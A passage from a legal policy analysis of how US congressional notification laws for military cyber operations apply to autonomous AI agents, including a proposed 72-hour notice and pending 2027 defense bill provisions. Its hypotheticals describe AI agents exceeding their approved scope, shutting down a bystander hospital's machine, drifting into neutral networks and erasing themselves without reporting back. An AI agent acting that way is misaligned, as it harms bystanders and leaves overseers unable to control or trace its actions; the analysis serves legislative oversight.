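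The Secretary writes the procedures for complying and must send the committees any change at least 14 days before adopting it. The procedures could settle some questions the statute leaves open, but the department does not appear to have published them.

If someone discloses a sensitive operation without authorization, the Secretary must, as far as practicable, ensure that the committees are notified immediately. The first notice can be spoken, but a signed written notice must follow within 48 hours. If a foreign hospital found an agent's traces on its own machine, that probably wouldn't count as an unauthorized disclosure, because nobody with access to the secret had revealed it.

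Congress last amended section 395 in January 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes no change to the section, but it covers only selected provisions of that act.

### What makes an operation sensitive

An operation must meet every condition in the table before the Secretary has to report it. Both offensive and defensive cyber operations can qualify.

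| Condition in section 395 | Where an agent strains it |
|---|---|
| The armed forces carry out the operation | A contractor's agent might do part of the work |
| It is intended to achieve a cyber effect against a country, including its armed forces and proxies, or against a foreign terrorist organization | The agent may affect somebody whom no person intended to affect |
| The United States is not in hostilities with that adversary, or has not publicly acknowledged them | The agent may leave an enemy's network for a neutral country's |
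| It has at least one risk rating of medium or high, or the Secretary considers notice appropriate | The agent may depart from the plan that people rated |

The first condition excludes the hacking program in the August 2026 memorandum, because the armed forces don't carry out its operations. The contractor pilot in the Senate's defense bill comes closer to meeting it, because Cyber Command would direct the work and so arguably carry it out. But the pilot covers only gaining and keeping access, which may not be a "cyber effect", a term that section 395 doesn't define.

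The traffickers in Mexico may not meet the condition on adversaries, because a criminal group is neither a country nor, ordinarily, a terrorist organization. But the State Department designated several Mexican cartels as terrorist organizations in February 2025, so the duty to report could depend on which cartel rented the server. The hospital outage in the third country doesn't meet the condition by itself, because no one intended an effect against the hospital or that country's government. The outage is reportable only if it results from an operation against a cartel that meets the condition.

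The hostilities condition excludes openly acknowledged wars. If the administration acknowledged hostilities with Iran during this year's fighting, section 395 would not have covered a cyber operation against Iranian forces, however risky. If an agent launched in such a war disabled a machine in a neighboring country, the Secretary could argue that the 48-hour duty never applied because Iran was the only adversary anyone intended to affect.

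The fourth condition has five ratings, and one of them at medium or high is enough:

- The collateral effects estimate.
- The intelligence that the operation would gain or lose.
- The probability of political retaliation, which the section takes from an assessment in the concept of operations.
- The probability of detection, when the military doesn't intend the target to notice.
- The collateral effects that result.

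Four of these ratings normally come from planning, although the section ties only the retaliation rating to the concept of operations. Only the last item on the list clearly depends on what happened. An agent that shuts down the hospital's laboratory machine can therefore make an operation reportable through its results, even if the planners rated every risk as low. But suppose the agent instead enters a government ministry's network, the network's owners catch it, and the ministry expels two American diplomats. The planners had rated the probabilities of detection and retaliation as low, and those ratings don't change. Unless the agent also caused enough collateral damage, nothing in the list clearly requires a notice. The list is less clear about lost intelligence, because that item doesn't use the word "estimate" or "probability" and a lawyer could read it to cover an actual loss.

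Planners assess how particular governments would react, so if the agent moves into a country that the plan never mentioned, the section on retaliation also has no assessment of that country to rely on.

The section also doesn't specify who makes the determination. It covers an operation that "is determined to" have one of these ratings or results, but that could be determined by an operator who sees unexpected damage or only by the Secretary's staff. Read literally, the duty doesn't arise if nobody notices the damage, because nobody has determined anything. The section doesn't define "medium" either, so how much harm Congress hears about depends on the department's own scale.

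The Secretary could fix much of this without new legislation by deciding that every operation in which an agent may choose targets is appropriate for notice. That would satisfy the fourth condition regardless of the ratings. It would not extend notice to operations in openly acknowledged wars or against undesignated criminal groups, because the other conditions would still apply.

### How many operations an agent carries out

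Section 395 never defines an operation, so it is unclear whether to count each machine, each agent, each approval or the whole campaign. Nobody would seriously count each decision as an operation. In the earlier example, 200 agents put 1,200 decisions an hour to their reviewers, or 18,000 over 15 hours. If each required a notice, the committees would receive 18,000 notices, and staff who spent ten minutes on each would need 3,000 hours to read them.

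Counting each agent's actions as a separate operation can leave harm unreported. Suppose the department's scale treats fewer than 10 disabled machines as a low collateral effect, and 12 agents each disable five machines that belong to bystanders. None of the 12 operations would be reportable for its collateral effects, even though together they disabled 60 machines.

Counting in large units delays the notice instead. In the cargo-flight case, the Secretary pre-authorized a response for thirty days. Suppose the software responds on day 3. If that response is the operation, the notice is due on day 5. If the operation is the whole thirty-day permission, the notice is due on day 32, almost a month after the response took down a foreign server.

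The approved plan is probably the most defensible unit. The section refers to "the associated concept of operations", which suggests that each operation has a plan and that the ratings belong to that plan. This approach works well for an agent sent against a listed server. For a standing permission, the better reading is that each response is a separate operation under a shared plan, since the plan produces no effect until something triggers it. The department could state this in its procedures and also require planners to add up the effects of all agents working under one plan.

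### An effect on day 9, discovered on day 30

In another version of the hospital case, the traffickers belong to a designated cartel, and planners rate every risk of the operation as low. On day 0 the command deploys the agent, which has no communications link back to the command. On day 9 the agent disables the listed server in Mexico, exceeds its scope by shutting down the hospital's laboratory machine in the third country, and erases itself. On day 30 an American analyst reads about the outage and connects it to the agent. The military's wider campaign against the cartel ends on day 60.

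| The 48 hours run from | Notice due | What the Secretary could report by then |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, day 0 | Day 2 | An agent is running, a week before it affects anything |
| The effect, day 9 | Day 11 | At most the outage in Mexico, because nobody knows about the hospital |
| Discovery, day 30 | Day 32 | The hospital's outage, 23 days after it began |
| The end of the campaign, day 60 | Day 62 | Both outages, 53 days after they began |

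Deployment is a poor starting point for the 48 hours because notice is due "following such operation," and at deployment the operation has only begun. Counting from the end of the campaign works only if the whole campaign is one operation, and that reading would let the Secretary postpone notice by continuing to fight. The remaining possible deadlines are day 11 and day 32. The section doesn't mention discovery, so if the operation ended on day 9, the deadline passed 19 days before anyone knew there was something to report, and the Secretary could send only a late notice.

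The word "determined" can be read to mean that the duty arises on day 30 and the notice is due on day 32. The planners' ratings gave no reason for a notice, and the department could not have determined before day 30 that the operation resulted in medium or high collateral effects. This is the most sensible result, but a command that never checks what its agents did would never make the determination, so this reading gives commands an incentive to choose agents that don't report.

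If the planners had instead rated the risk of retaliation as medium, a notice would have been due on day 11 whatever the results. It would have described the server in Mexico and omitted the hospital, and it would have been accurate as far as anyone knew. Section 395 doesn't require the Secretary to correct a notice that proves incomplete. The covert action statute handles this better because it requires the President to notify the intelligence committees of any significant change in a covert action he has already approved.

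A 21-day delay is not unusually long. OpenAI took 54 days to record the Medicare breach, even though it held the logs the whole time. With the same delay, the command would learn about the hospital on day 63 and report it by day 65.

Congress could amend the section so that a second 48-hour clock starts when anyone in the department learns that an operation exceeded its approval. For agents that don't report back, it could also require notice at a fixed time, such as 14 days after deployment, if the command still can't say what the agent did. In this case, the committees would have heard on day 14 that the military had lost track of an agent, 16 days before the analyst read about the hospital.

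### Other reports that Congress receives

Several other laws require reports on military or secret operations. The table applies them to the same timeline, with day 0 on October 1.

| Duty | Who receives the report | When | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 396, use of a cyber weapon | Defense committees | Within 48 hours of the use | Day 11, if the Army had approved the agent as a weapon |
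| Section 484, quarterly briefing | Defense committees | Every quarter | Day 92 at the earliest |
| Section 130f, sensitive military operations | Defense committees | Within 48 hours of the operation | Probably none |
| Covert action | Intelligence committees | Ordinarily before the action begins | None, because the law treats the operation as military |
| War Powers Resolution | The Speaker of the House and the President pro tempore of the Senate | Within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities | Almost certainly none |

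Section 396, also in the U.S. Code, covers some operations that section 395 misses. It applies regardless of the operation's risk rating, the adversary, or whether hostilities are under way, so it would cover a low-risk operation against an undesignated gang or an operation during open war. The 48 hours run from the use of the weapon, which is easier to date than the end of an operation. The section also requires quarterly reports on legal reviews of cyber weapons. These give only combined results, but the committees can learn from them whether lawyers have been clearing any agents.

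But the 48-hour requirement covers only a capability that a military department has approved for use as a weapon under international law. If a service skipped the weapons review because it had acquired an agent for spying, section 396, read literally, would not require notice when the agent later erased a server. Congress could close that gap by requiring notice whenever the military uses software to disrupt, damage or delete something, whether or not lawyers had reviewed the software.

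The section 484 briefing is the broadest, covering all offensive cyber operations and significant defensive ones from the previous quarter, including clandestine ones, whatever their risk. If day 0 is October 1, the quarter ends on day 91 and the briefing comes after that, at least 83 days after the hospital lost its machine. The committees could still change a policy at that point, but it would be much too late for them to help the hospital. The department would also need to have discovered the outage by then.

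Section 130f is the older 48-hour rule for physical operations. According to the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations*, it covers operations to kill or capture specific people, operations in self-defense or in defense of foreign partners, and operations to free someone from hostile forces. Read literally, the self-defense category could include a pre-authorized cyber response to an attack, with no risk rating needed. Pentagon lawyers would probably answer that Congress wrote a separate rule for cyber operations, which seems right, though this isn't stated in section 130f.

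Malik and colleagues write that the executive ordinarily reports covert action to the full intelligence committees, but in extraordinary circumstances may limit the first notice to eight leaders of Congress and of those committees. The defense committees therefore oversee an agent under Cyber Command, while the intelligence committees would oversee the same model if the CIA ran it. Section 395 excludes covert action, which avoids double reporting as long as the executive classifies each operation correctly. If an agent does something that neither the President nor the Secretary authorized, lawyers could argue over how to classify it while neither set of committees is notified.

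The War Powers Resolution is the least useful of the notification laws for these operations. It concerns sending armed forces into hostilities, or into foreign territory equipped for combat, and software on a foreign server is hard to fit into either category. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to hostilities, partly because American forces faced little danger. That argument is even stronger for an operation that puts no American at risk. Sections 395 and 396 do not change the Resolution.

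### The proposed 72-hour notice

Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorizing an autonomous cyber system for offensive operations that could affect civilian infrastructure. The requirement would cover systems that can start cyber operations without a person approving each one at the time. The notice would confirm that officials had established who was deploying the system and who commanded it, and had assessed proportionality. It would also identify the target scope and foreseeable collateral effects, but not the underlying intelligence. The public would get a redacted summary.

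Sections 395 and 396 have required 48-hour notices for many cyber operations since 2017. Malik and colleagues nonetheless justify the American version partly with a mistaken comparison between the 48-hour rule in section 130f and the quarterly briefing. They conclude that a single strike on a named person requires notice within two days, while one aggregate briefing covers a whole quarter of cyber operations. Section 394, which they cite, mentions section 395 as a separate reporting duty. Their claim that neither set of committees sees a record of a particular deployment is therefore wrong for sensitive operations and for approved cyber weapons.

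Section 130f is still stricter in one respect, because it covers every operation to kill or capture a specific person, however low the risk. A cyber operation requires 48-hour notice only if it is rated medium or high risk, uses an approved weapon, or is one the Secretary chooses to include. If planners rated an AI agent's operation as low risk and its software had not been approved as a weapon, the operation could still appear only in the quarterly briefing. All the 48-hour rules also require notice only after the operation. Notice at authorization would be new for military cyber operations, and section 395 would be a more natural place for it than section 484, which Malik and colleagues suggest amending.

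Their mistake also affects their comparison of six countries. They found that the British, Australian and French oversight committees have privileged access to secrets but generally may not examine particular ongoing operations. Germany's committee lacks jurisdiction over military cyber forces, and India's defense committee has no right to classified operational briefings. They concluded that at most one country, the United States, has committees that could lawfully receive a 72-hour notice, and that these are the intelligence committees, which could receive it only for operations under intelligence law. But the American defense committees already receive notices of particular military operations, so the United States is better prepared than the comparison suggests.

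In the hospital case, if the Secretary had authorized the operation on day 0, the 72-hour notice would have reached the committees by day 3, six days before either machine went down. But the notice would have listed the server in Mexico and harm that planners considered unlikely. It would have helped only if a committee staffer had asked whether the agent could call home or what would happen if the traffickers moved. Malik and colleagues don't require the notice to include the agent's limits, test record or communications, which would be the most useful facts for prompting such questions.

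The proposal is weaker than current law for fast operations. Suppose the Secretary approves an operation and an agent finishes it in 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time in the British test. If section 395 applies, its deadline falls about 63 hours after the approval, nine hours before the proposal's 72-hour deadline. The existing deadline comes first whenever an operation ends within a day of its approval. The proposal helps most with standing permissions, because the committees would learn about a thirty-day pre-authorization while it was still in force, perhaps before it had been used.

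It also excludes purely defensive AI tools, to avoid discouraging governments from using them. But a government could apply that label to a pre-authorized response that disables a foreign server to stop an attack. Section 395 covers defensive operations, and any new rule for agents should also cover them when they affect someone else's machine.

To keep officials from sending empty notices, the proposal would let legislators question, in closed session, the people who carried out the review. Officials could easily write a false summary, but several people would find it much harder to keep up the same false story under questioning. Malik and colleagues concede that this oversight takes a lot of effort and that, based on research on Congress, legislators can be expected to do too little of it. They also acknowledge that they know of no direct test of their idea with classified programs. They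 expect a dated notice to make the task small enough for legislators to take on, which is plausible but unproven.

They also recognize that an executive could avoid the duty by never formally deciding that a system meets the definition, so they attach the duty to the authorization itself, which a Secretary can't skip. This is good drafting because the word "determined" in section 395 leaves room for that kind of avoidance.

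### Secrecy and workload

Notifying Congress before an operation is riskier than notifying it afterward, because a leak could warn the target. Malik and colleagues reply that their notice contains only confirmations and a scope, and that legislatures already handle secret material in closed session. But a target would want to know the scope, and four full committees and their staffs are a large audience. Congress could adopt the approach used for covert action and limit the early notice to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee, eight people in all. The full committees would receive notice after the operation.

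Another option comes from Canada, whose security committee may review any national security activity unless it is ongoing and the minister decides that a review would do harm. The minister must give reasons and can block the review only until the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would adapt this so that the committee receives the record at once but may have to wait to examine it. This answers most of the secrecy objection, since an unread record is unlikely to compromise an operation. But in the hospital case, nobody outside the department would ask questions before day 9.

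The public summary would be hard to justify for a clandestine operation, because even a heavily redacted one would confirm that the operation took place. An annual count of authorizations involving autonomous agents would reveal much less.

Malik and colleagues don't discuss the department's workload, which depends almost entirely on whether each approved plan or each agent launch requires a notice. If the department approved 10 such plans a month, it would write 120 notices a year. If each notice led to half a day of questions for two reviewers, the sessions would take about 960 hours a year, or half of one person's working year. Even a force with few experts could handle that. If every agent launch needed its own notice, a single operation with 200 agents would require 200 notices, more than the 120 for a whole year of approvals. Workload is therefore a good reason to require notice per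 approval, but a weak reason to oppose early notice altogether.

### Bills pending in late 2026

Provisions Congress is working on for the 2027 defense act would create a different kind of report. MeriTalk reported that the bill the House passed in July includes a program to identify, track and fix AI incidents across the department. The text a House subcommittee considered in May (House Armed Services Committee, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*) counts it as an incident when an AI system "operates outside approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails". The definition also covers unintended harm, and cases in which significant harm could reasonably have happened but did not.

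The hospital case would easily meet that definition, which doesn't depend on risk ratings, hostilities or the identity of the adversary. The definition would also cover an agent that entered the hospital's machine but stopped in time. Reports under the program would describe risks and corrective actions in unclassified form, with an optional classified annex. The committee's summary presents the program as a way to track and correct problems. It doesn't describe notifying Congress of each incident within 48 hours, so the program would supplement section 395 but could not replace it.

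Another provision in the May text would give the Secretary a year to update Directive 3000.09 and related policies, with rules on auditability and on notifications for systems that officials approve conditionally. The Secretary would report to the defense committees at least twice a year through 2032 on the systems and uses the department had reviewed. The committees would learn about an agent before it acted outside its limits only if the updated policy covered cyber tools, and the provision doesn't mention the directive's cyber exclusion.

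The May text's cyber title lists no amendment to section 395. Notice of covert action would more naturally belong in the separate intelligence authorization bill.

None of this is law. Senate Democrats blocked debate on their chamber's version on July 14, when a motion to begin failed with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, according to MeriTalk. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House arranged to attach its bill to a voter identification measure that Senate leaders say lacks the votes. Committee staff have nevertheless been reconciling the two defense bills since September. In mid-November, Legal 500 expected a compromise to pass, probably after negotiators removed or changed some partisan House provisions.

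Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Armed Services Committee, thinks the defense policy bill and the Pentagon's spending bill will "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Temporary government funding runs out on December 11, and some Democrats would rather extend it into the new year. If the policy bill is also delayed until then, the incident program, like the contractor pilot, would have to start again in the next Congress.
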